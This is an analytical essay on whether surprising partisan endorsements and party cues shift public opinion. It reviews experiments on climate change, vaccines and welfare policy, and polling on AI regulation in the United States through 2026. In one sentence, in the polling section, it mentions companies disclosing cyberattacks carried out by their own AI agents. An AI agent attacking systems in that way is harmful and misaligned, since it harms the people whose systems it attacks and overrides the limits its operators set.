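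Cukierman and Tommasi draw much of their evidence from Latin America. Carlos Menem led Argentina's Peronists, who had close ties to the unions, but he privatised companies and opened the economy. The centrist government before him had tried privatisation with little success, and unions linked to the Peronists had been among its fiercest opponents. Victor Paz Estenssoro, a leader of a movement with socialist leanings, stabilised Bolivia's economy in 1985. Cukierman and Tommasi also cite a comparison of 13 market reforms. Right-wing governments carried out only three of them, and two of those governments were the military dictatorships in Chile and South Korea.

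These cases fit the theory but do not test it very hard, since it was developed to explain well-known reversals. The paper acknowledges that Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative, privatised British industry, as her party's views would predict. Under the theory, reversals should also be rare, because politicians have reason to go so far against type only in unusual conditions.

If the argument applies to AI, a Republican president who had seen alarming test results might find it easier than a Democrat to convince the public that strict rules were necessary. A Democrat would have the same advantage in removing them. Trump is an imperfect example, since he cannot run again and the argument relies partly on politicians wanting to be re-elected. But unlike most podcast hosts and campaigners, his administration may have information that the public lacks, because some developers can give it early access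 to their models under the June 2026 order.

For an unexpected endorsement to carry weight, the disagreement also has to be about facts. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish policy questions that better information could settle from those that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. If a Republican who dislikes regulation supports testing whether AI models can help build weapons, voters can reasonably infer that the danger may be real. If he supports limits on sexual chatbots, they mostly learn about his moral views.

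### Climate experiments

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) tested whether real people respond this way, using an online experiment with 1,338 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every participant read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. One group read nothing else. The others also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians, with the same main quotation in each. All participants then rated their agreement with statements about climate change on a ten-point scale.

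The Republican correction was the most persuasive to Republicans and independents. *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reported that this correction had up to 15 per cent more influence than the scientists' correction on whether people thought climate change was serious. Democratic participants also agreed more with climate science after a correction from a Republican than from a Democrat.

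However, the 15 per cent is the top of a range, and only about a fifth of the experiment's sample was Republican, so around 65 Republicans read each version. In a pilot with 970 people, Republicans' average agreement that the climate is changing was 6.4 without a correction, 7.2 after one from scientists and 7.6 after one from Republicans. The last two groups had 46 and 64 members, so chance could easily explain the difference between 7.2 and 7.6. The two corrections were also worded differently, which further weakens the comparison.

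In a trial published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested conservative messengers in ordinary online advertising. They randomly divided zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, into two groups. For a month in summer 2019, they showed videos about climate change in only one group. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical academic and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina.

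The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it, half of whom lived where the videos ran. The second survey included 540 Republicans. According to The Journalist's Resource, 40 per cent of Republicans in the areas with videos said global warming was real, compared with 33 per cent elsewhere. In the areas with videos, 29 per cent said people cause it, compared with 19 per cent elsewhere, and 41 per cent said it will harm future generations, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere.

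Those are large differences for a month of advertising in which people saw an average of about seven videos. But the trial compared people who saw conservative messengers with people who saw no videos, so scientists or Democrats might have done just as well with the same airtime. Democrats who saw the videos were also six points more likely to call global warming real and nine points more likely to say that people cause it, so the messengers' politics cannot be the whole explanation. The audience was also favourable, since the advertisers targeted conservatives with middling views on climate change, as Grist reported.

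Another experiment cast more doubt on the messenger's importance. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) tested corrections about climate change, the threat from Covid-19 and the effectiveness of vaccines, comparing plain corrections with ones that cited a scientific consensus. Consensus corrections endorsed by the participant's own party worked no better than plain ones. Participants found corrections endorsed by the other party less credible, and these may even have backfired.

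That result does not contradict the theory outright, because the models depend on surprise, and a politician from one's own party may be trustworthy without being surprising. Still, it is a reason to compare an unusual endorser with a good plain message before crediting the endorser with the effect.

### Trump and the Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccination allowed researchers to test an endorsement's effect on behaviour as well as belief. Many of Trump's supporters were reluctant to get a vaccine, although he had recommended it. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues turned his comments from Fox News interviews into a 27-second advertisement. In October 2021 they spent $100,000 showing it to millions of YouTube users in a randomised trial across American counties.

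The average county that received the advertisement gained an estimated 103 vaccinations. The total across 1,014 counties was about 104,000, at less than a dollar per vaccination. But the estimate is quite uncertain. If the advertisement had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable almost one time in ten. Researchers usually want that figure to be one in twenty or lower.

Smaller studies disagree. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed videos to some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump endorse the vaccine were 85 per cent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" about their vaccination intentions. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, which surveyed unvaccinated people in April 2021, found only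 mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives.

That study suggests timing explains part of the difference from earlier, more positive results. The earlier researchers had asked about a hypothetical vaccine in the summer of 2020, before any was available. By the following April, half of American adults had received one, and those still unvaccinated were more hesitant. If that explanation is right, supporters of an AI rule would do better to find unusual endorsers before the public has taken sides.

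Health authorities also worked with researchers on a longer series of experiments, *Endorsements vs. information*. In these experiments, party-aligned endorsers often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsements made some people more willing and others less. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people.

Trump's endorsement is a difficult test of the theory. It may have surprised people who associated his side with distrust of the vaccine, but many of them also followed him as their leader. An experiment that shows only his video cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of loyalty.

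### How the advantage wears off

People may also give surprising advice less weight than Bayes' rule implies they should. In a laboratory experiment on biased sources, participants trusted information too much when it matched the source's bias and too little when it went against that bias. In the worked example, such listeners would raise their belief after the opponent's endorsement, but perhaps to well below 90 per cent.

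What people learn may not last. Goldberg and his colleagues did not measure how long the effects they found lasted. In other experiments, accurate articles about climate science made readers better informed and more supportive of government action, but most of the gain had disappeared by later surveys. Opinion pieces that questioned the science reversed the gain in accuracy. A politician who endorses an AI rule once and then moves on is therefore unlikely to have much effect on voters at the next election.

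These experiments also tested members of the public rather than legislators. Legislators have staff and private briefings, and they can call an endorser to ask what changed his mind. They may also care less about whether he is right than about whether his support protects them from an attack in their next primary. Hawley's early opposition to the moratorium could have given other Republicans that protection without teaching them anything about AI.

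When Inglis first reached Congress, he knew only that Al Gore, a Democrat, wanted action on climate change, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me", he told The Christian Science Monitor (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*). Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. Few legislators will get comparable direct experience of a frontier model.

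An endorser also loses some credibility with each endorsement. If the opponent of regulation in the worked example supports one rule after another, listeners will start to see him as a supporter, and his next endorsement will leave them nearer 40 per cent than 90. He can slow this by continuing to oppose rules he thinks are bad. Safety groups that press him to join every campaign make his support less useful to themselves.

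A politician who breaks with his party may soon lose influence within it. Inglis lost a Republican primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such a risk helps make a Republican's support persuasive, because voters can see that he has something to lose. By the time Inglis appeared in the 2019 advertisements, he had been out of Congress for more than eight years and could no longer vote on a climate bill.

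## How party leaders' positions become their voters' positions

Inglis at first ignored climate change because Al Gore wanted action on it. He was responding to a party cue, which is information that a party or its leaders support or oppose a policy. People use such cues to form their own views. Few voters can judge whether a company should, before releasing a model, test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but many more know whether they usually agree with Trump or with leading Democrats.

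*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes people who rely on such shortcuts as "cognitive misers", who gather only as much information on a complex subject as they think they need. Educated people rely on these shortcuts too, and they are quicker to notice where their party stands and better at finding arguments for its position. So when party leaders disagree openly, Republicans and Democrats with college degrees tend to be further apart than those without.

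### From a statement to a party position

The process usually starts when a party leader takes a position that reporters consider worth covering. Their stories connect the policy with the leader's party, sometimes only by listing who supports it. Supporters who had no firm opinion adopt the leader's, and some people on the other side turn against the policy. A legislator who disagrees with the party line then has to explain the disagreement to voters who had no view a year earlier, and perhaps face a challenger in the next primary. Fewer legislators dissent, so the party looks more united and its position becomes clearer to everyone else.

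AI policy had hardly entered this process a few years ago. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support often crossed party lines, partly because legislators had no established party position to follow. Sponsors could also choose which older policy area to attach a bill to. A bill on algorithms in criminal justice enters an existing partisan dispute, which its sponsor may avoid by writing about a less contested subject.

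Jacobson and her co-authors name four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue ends up in. The policy area matters because of issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Agreement became harder as AI became attached to areas that one party owned and as legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Early agreement may have been weaker than it appears, since only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took the survey and the case studies covered only bills that passed.

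People rely most on party cues when they cannot tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. In an LSE (2019) article, political scientists Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix write that people tended to follow their party, whichever side it took, on questions such as whether a state should change its balance between sales and income taxes. They needed less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits. Rules for frontier models are probably closer to the tax example, because a requirement to report incidents is not obviously liberal or conservative.

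### When supporters follow

The best-known experiments on this are in *Party over Policy*, a 2003 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. He had liberal and conservative university students read about a welfare programme. One version was unusually generous, paying a family with one child about $800 a month for up to eight years. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after eighteen months. Among students who read nothing about the parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one.

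Cohen told other students where Democrats and Republicans in Congress stood on the programme, and these students mostly followed their party. Liberals supported the harsh programme if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. When he asked them for their reasons, they pointed to the programme's details and their own philosophy of government. They thought other people were more likely than they were to follow a party.

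The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on voters who have heard an issue argued over for months, because students reading about an invented programme have little except the party label to go on. But *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites Hill and Huber (2019), who found a similar effect with real votes in Congress. People who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved their views towards those of their party's members.

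James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) asked whether the distance between the parties affects how people weigh arguments. They ran survey experiments on offshore oil drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants read arguments for and against each policy. The researchers had tested the arguments beforehand, so they knew which ones people found strong.

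Some participants read nothing about the parties. The others read that one party tended to favour the policy and the other to oppose it. Some of this group also read that the parties were not very far apart and that each had members on both sides. The rest of the group also read that the parties were far apart and that most members agreed with their own party.

When the parties seemed close, the side with the stronger argument generally gained support, as it did when participants read nothing about parties. When the parties seemed far apart, participants followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they felt more confident in the opinions they formed this way. If the same is true of AI, a good argument for or against a safety rule will now change fewer minds than it would have in 2023, because Congress had sorted by party on the issue by mid-2026.

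All of this evidence comes from the United States. Alexandra Flores and her colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people to rate policies for managing COVID-19 and varied who proposed them. Across these countries, people supported a policy more when it came from politicians on their own side than when the same policy came from the other side, and the United States was not exceptionally polarised.

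Flores and her colleagues also found that policies from nonpartisan experts, or from a coalition of both sides, had broader support. The American vaccine experiments in *Endorsements vs. information* are consistent with this. But participants in the international study trusted the experts about as much as they trusted their own politicians, and AI experts may not enjoy the same standing. Many work for the companies that a rule would cover, and others belong to groups whose funding opponents have attacked.

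Solar geoengineering, the idea of reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, is a closer comparison to frontier AI in that most people cannot assess the risks of either technology for themselves. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, participants heard about it from a messenger of their own party or of the other party, then rated their support from 0 to 10.

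| Participants | Support after a Republican messenger | Support after a Democratic messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.85 | 3.48 |
| Democrats | 5.54 | 5.95 |

Democratic participants supported the technology more than Republican participants did, by about 1.7 points with a Republican messenger and almost 2.5 with a Democratic one. The messenger's party therefore changed the gap by about 0.8 points. Participants mostly kept their opinion of the technology even when they trusted the messenger more. Having a messenger from their own party raised Republicans' trust in the messenger by 1.03 points and Democrats' by 1.26, around three times the change in support for the technology.

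### When opponents react

That experiment cannot show whether Republicans moved towards the Republican messenger or away from the Democrat, because either would produce the same 0.37-point difference. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third group that hears the same information without attribution to anyone. Several studies of party cues have lacked such a group.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) looked for backlash in climate news. They measured how often Democratic and Republican politicians appeared in coverage over several decades and compared this with polls. They found that messages from Democrats had been more common in mainstream coverage, and that increases in those messages tended to precede increases in Republican scepticism. The usual account is instead that Republican politicians and organised sceptics taught Republican voters to doubt climate science.

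Inglis's reaction to Gore fits this pattern well. Still, the order of events is only moderately good evidence of cause. Something else, such as a proposal for an expensive climate law, could have led Democrats to speak up and Republicans to become more sceptical soon afterwards. Mainstream coverage may also not reflect what Republicans were hearing on talk radio. But the finding makes it harder to assume that a party's voters take cues only from their own leaders.

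If AI follows the same course, Democrats could turn some Republican voters against safety rules by championing them, even if Trump said nothing. Trump could do the same to Democratic voters by praising a rule. A politician who backs a policy may therefore raise support for it in their own party and lower it in the other. Which effect is larger will depend on how many people in each party already have an opinion.

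In some experiments, people have moved towards the other party's position, the opposite of backlash. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that this sometimes happened when people also knew their own party's view and could answer with a number instead of yes or no. On a website about his extension of this research, Hertz (2021) reports that Republicans raised their preferred minimum wage by 29 cents for each extra dollar that Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, was said to favour. He found no similar movement on national security spending or an infrastructure bill.

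Hertz suggests that the minimum wage may be different because most Republicans already favoured an increase. An AI rule can also include a number, such as the number of days a company has to report an incident. A Republican who would reject "the Democrats' reporting bill" might accept a 15-day deadline after learning that Democrats want three days and his own party wants 30. Nobody seems to have tested this, though a test would be inexpensive.

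### Why arguments still persuade

In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether it is pointless to argue with people once their party leader has taken a position, as Cohen's results with students might suggest. Their experiment used 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants read a message, some learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position, and some received both.

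In the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), party leaders' positions influenced people, often more than arguments did. But the arguments moved people about as much when their leader disagreed as when they heard nothing from the leader. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, describes participants as treating the leader's view and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the result held up under several further checks. An error in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

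A leader's opposition to a rule can outweigh a good argument for it, even when the argument persuades some voters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 100 Republicans support a rule requiring AI models to be tested before release. A good argument for the rule would raise this to 55, and opposition from Trump would lower it to 38. If the two effects add together, support would fall to 43 among Republicans who hear both.

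The argument has gained five supporters in either case, as Tappin and his colleagues would expect. Someone who saw only that support fell from 50 to 43 might conclude that Republicans had ignored the argument. This reading removes much of the apparent conflict with Cohen's findings. Cohen showed that party can outweigh what a policy contains, while Tappin and his colleagues measured whether an argument still adds anything once people know their party's position.

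The disagreement with Druckman and his colleagues is more serious, because they found that party conflict made arguments less persuasive. Their participants read competing arguments and a description of two parties that were each united and far apart from each other. Participants in the later experiment read a message on one side and one leader's position, without the talking points that friendly broadcasters would normally supply. The later study also covered 24 issues, while Druckman's covered two. It is better evidence about a typical issue, but it may understate what happens when a whole party and its media campaign against a rule.

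It probably also matters whether the party label is attached to the policy or to the person making the argument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive, though most of the effect remained. For AI policy, this suggests that calling a testing institute or a group of researchers partisan could do damage that a leader's opposition to their proposal would not.

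Party leaders may influence voters less through ordinary news than experiments suggest. Skytte (2025) found that party positions in real news stories barely changed most people's policy views, although experiments with artificial material had commonly found strong effects (*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*). News stories usually contain more information about the policy itself than that material does. Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow party cues, while asking people to think harder had no measurable effect (described in NOMIS Foundation, *Policy over party*, 2026).

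However, people hear Trump's position on a major issue many times, so much of the effect on their views may already have happened before researchers show them one more article. A weak result from a single story is therefore compatible with a large shift over a year or two.

### Experiments about AI

Polls cannot show how far party leaders have shaped voters' views of AI. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some Republicans about the technology. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked opinion daily, found that Republican support overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election. It could offer only possible reasons, such as Elon Musk's growing association with AI and the approaching change of president.

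As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have attached different parties' endorsements to the same AI safety rule and measured support for the rule. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which the Institute for Family Studies published in January, comes closest. The institute campaigns against federal preemption, and Toscano is the conservative who had called Sacks a representative of Big Tech.

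Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger groups in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. They randomly assigned each participant either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district in 2026, and one AI position that the candidate supported: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They then asked whether that position made the participant more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

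Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, among both Trump and Harris voters from 2024. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican-leaning voters penalised Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the states where he had done worst, they favoured such candidates. Toscano and Stone conclude that no "pro-AI positions" are winners for politicians, which is in tension with the result from the states where Trump had done worst.

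The red-state result counts against a simple version of the theory that voters follow their leader. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws weeks before the institute published the survey, and his strongest states should have been the most willing to follow him. Many participants may not have known his position, since the question did not mention it, or they may have cared more about their state's right to make its own laws. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

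It also provides little evidence on whether a party's backing makes a rule more popular. Participants reported how a position would affect their vote, which people predict poorly, as Toscano and Stone accept. Someone might like a testing rule and still refuse to vote for a Democrat who proposed it. The results are more useful for the last step of the process. They suggest that a red-state Republican could have opposed Trump on preemption in early 2026 with little risk from his own voters, though donors and party leaders could still have punished him.

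*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of political messages that named no party. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation and promised policies to match, while 3,304 read no statement.

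The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, so optimists reacted most to bad news about jobs and pessimists to good news. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people 3 to 3.5 points less willing to sign any petition on the subject. When the researchers followed up with 2,991 participants about two months later, they no longer found an effect on policy views.

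Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation. By polarisation they mean how many people chose a strongly optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one, not the gap between parties. The speaker also had no party label, so participants had no party to side with or oppose. The result fits the evidence that people listen to arguments, but it cannot show what would have happened if the pessimist had been Bernie Sanders or the optimist David Sacks.

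*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports another experiment, in which some of 4,451 Americans were told in June 2024 that either Democrats or Republicans were using AI to deceive voters. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents. Across the research as a whole, news of deceptive uses increased support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development. A party's deceptive use of AI can therefore increase demand for AI rules without making the party much less popular.

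*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI, but the messages came from scientists and journalists with no party label. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from August 21 to November 1, 2026. It asks some participants to think about their economic identity before they divide $100 between organisations and state their policy views. It does not vary who endorses a policy either.

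### What a direct test would need

A direct test of party leaders' influence would give every participant the same short description of one rule, such as a duty to test frontier models before release. One group would read only the description. Four other groups would also read who supported the rule: Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, leaders of both parties, or independent experts. All groups would answer the same question about the rule. Without the first group, researchers could not tell whether an endorsement raised support or caused a backlash. Comparison with the expert group would show whether politicians' endorsements have any effect beyond that of an expert endorsement.

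Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that half of Republicans support the rule without an endorsement, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent. By the usual standard of statistical significance, they need about 1,560 Republicans in each of the two groups they are comparing. With five groups, and as many Democrats as Republicans, that comes to about 15,600 people. A smaller survey might find no effect even if there were one of that size.

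Adding an argument for the rule to half of the descriptions would show whether party endorsements make arguments about AI less persuasive, as Druckman and his colleagues would predict. Researchers would also need to survey the participants again weeks later, because the effects that Battiston and colleagues found faded quickly. And they should ask participants at the start where they think each party stands. After two executive orders and an election in which candidates of both parties talked about AI, some people in the group shown no endorser will already have one in mind.

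## How far opinion on AI has divided by party

By late 2026 voters had heard two presidents and many candidates take positions on AI. Polls give some idea of how far the parties have moved apart, but the answer depends on whether the pollster measures support for a rule or the difference in support between Democrats and Republicans. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans want companies to test their models, the gap is 20 points, but most people in both parties want the tests.

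Salience is how much attention and weight voters give an issue. A rule can be popular and still change hardly anyone's vote. Issue ownership is a separate question of which party voters trust to handle an issue. Voters may see that the parties disagree about AI and trust neither with it.

### Members of Congress

The division is widest in Congress, where most of the Republicans in Mathur's June 2026 database for NOTUS were positive about AI and most of the Democrats were critical. She usually counted members as critical if they had made sceptical statements or sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state AI rules. She usually counted members as positive if they argued for deregulation to speed up AI. A member who admires the technology but wants companies to test it could therefore count as critical.

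Mathur emailed every member to check her classifications. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She moved the dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their staff complained that the label was too simple. Dave Min of California, for example, had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI. His statement to Mathur also praised the technology's "tremendous innovation", and she moved him to the mixed group.

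Those changes affect the result. The database has 134 Democrats, so a dozen is about 9 per cent of them. Without the objections, the critical share of Democrats would have been nearly 70 per cent instead of nearly 60, about the same as the positive share of Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted a more positive label. (Mathur's party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255, not the 256 she reports, but one member makes no real difference to the percentages.)

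The database also leaves out more than half of Congress, because Mathur could classify only members who had said enough about AI or sponsored enough bills on it. Members who rarely mention AI probably have weaker views on it, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the members she classified.

Votes and joint bills suggest more agreement. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026) notes that a House committee passed an AI security bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. Two Democratic and two Republican senators were sponsoring the Future of AI Innovation Act, which aims to keep the United States ahead of China. Penta is a consultancy that urges companies to get involved before the parties settle into opposing positions, so it has a commercial reason to describe the issue as open. Committee chairs and party leaders also tend to hold votes on bills they expect to pass, so lopsided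 votes are easier to find than close ones.

Comparable figures for votes in state legislatures are hard to find, and the survey of state legislators by Jacobson and her co-authors predates ChatGPT.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI grew among local officials in both parties, and the gap between the parties halved. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and a new sample of 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent, and the Democratic share rose from 75 to 84 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16.

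The Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but the Democrats were more willing to support rules, as Democrats are on many other subjects. Most of the officials also said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which gives them good reason to look to their party for guidance. Both surveys came before either president had signed a major order on frontier models, so local officials may think quite differently now.

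### Voters' support for rules

Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, though most Republicans in Congress prefer light regulation. In December 2025 Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that 59 per cent of Republican voters wanted more. A Vanderbilt University poll three months later found that 61 per cent did, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In June 2026 a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, found that 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal government review of models before wide release, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. That October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61 per cent of Republican likely voters in Georgia supported more regulation.

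| Poll | Date | What people supported | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | More regulation to limit harm to society | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Vanderbilt, via Axios | March 2026 | Regulating AI | 56% | 61% | 5 points, Republicans higher |
| AI Policy Institute, via Fort Worth Star-Telegram | June 2026 | Formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
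| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia only | October 2026 | More government regulation instead of self-regulation | 82% | 61% | 21 points |

Republican support stays near 60 per cent across the polls, while Democratic support is much higher in the two later ones. If that reflects a real change, the parties have moved apart because Democrats became more supportive of regulation, not because Republicans turned against it. But the pollsters used different questions and samples, and the Georgia poll came after several companies had disclosed cyberattacks by their own AI agents. Measuring a trend reliably would require repeatedly asking a national sample the same question.

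In early 2026, 65 per cent of Americans, including most Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports almost no party divide over strict AI regulation in another poll, though the researchers had expected one because the parties usually differ over regulating business.

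Most people in both parties also support AI rules when a poll mentions some costs. In a Gallup poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The parties disagree more about whether to work with other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

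Concern about China has a similar effect. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents disagreed about whether to slow AI development and risk falling behind China, and Trump voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead.

### Views of AI itself

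Voters also differ by party over whether AI is good for society. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. The gap was wider on economic inequality, which 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans considered a high risk. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs.

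Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held that view in an AP-NORC poll that September, a gap of 22 points. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

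In Pew Research Center surveys in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say that AI's growing use concerned them more than it excited them, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats held this view, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Among all adults, the share rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, the date of Pew's latest survey (Pew Research Center, 2026).

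*Support for AI Development* shows more precisely when Republicans overtook Democrats in their support for AI. Since April 2024 the sociologist Jason Jones has paid 11 Americans a day to say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". He converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. In the 8,551 answers he had collected by the end of May 2026, Republicans' average support had been above Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election.

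Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. The Pew results fit this fairly well, because Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden but no longer were under Trump. Opinions of AI companies also fit. Republicans and Democrats viewed them about equally well in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable, according to a report on the Axios Harris Poll in The Washington Times (2026).

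Republicans have also become more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, according to Pew figures reported by Tech Brew. The headline of Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the same reversal in answers from February 2026. This is weaker evidence of a divide over AI itself, because people tend to trust the government more when their party runs it, so these answers could have changed even if nobody's views on AI had.

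Which party holds office cannot fully explain Jones's data. He estimates that overall support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by almost one point a year. If support had only followed the party in office, Republicans' gains after the election should have roughly offset Democrats' losses, unless his sample contained many more Democrats. The decline was steeper among younger people, and people explaining their answers increasingly mentioned water or electricity. Gallup (2026) also found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 say AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

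The change in party order could have other explanations. For example, Democrats may have been reacting to Elon Musk's ties to AI rather than to the loss of the presidency. Jones's monthly party averages are also imprecise, because he surveys only about 330 people a month across all parties, all from a website that pays people to take part in research. He plans to continue the survey until at least June 2027. His idea would get a better test under a Democratic president, but there cannot be one before January 2029 unless the presidency changes hands unexpectedly.

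Support for rules has depended less on who governs. Republican local officials became much more favourable to regulation between 2022 and 2023, under the same Democratic president. Republican voters have also continued to want more regulation under a Republican president who mostly opposes it.

### Salience and trust in the parties

Few voters seem to have chosen a candidate mainly because of AI before the 2026 campaign. Chris McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI played no part in the 2024 presidential election and was missing from Gallup's list of the most important issues in 2026. Navigator Research also found in December 2025 that few Americans considered it a top issue. McGuire nevertheless predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, because he expects it to cause large job losses and other disruption by then.

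Voters may have come to care more about AI since then, as data centres became prominent in major midterm races. But a voter who cares a lot about how data centres affect electricity bills may care very little about tests for dangerous abilities. A single measure of concern about "AI" would combine the two issues and overstate how many votes a senator could lose by opposing a testing rule.

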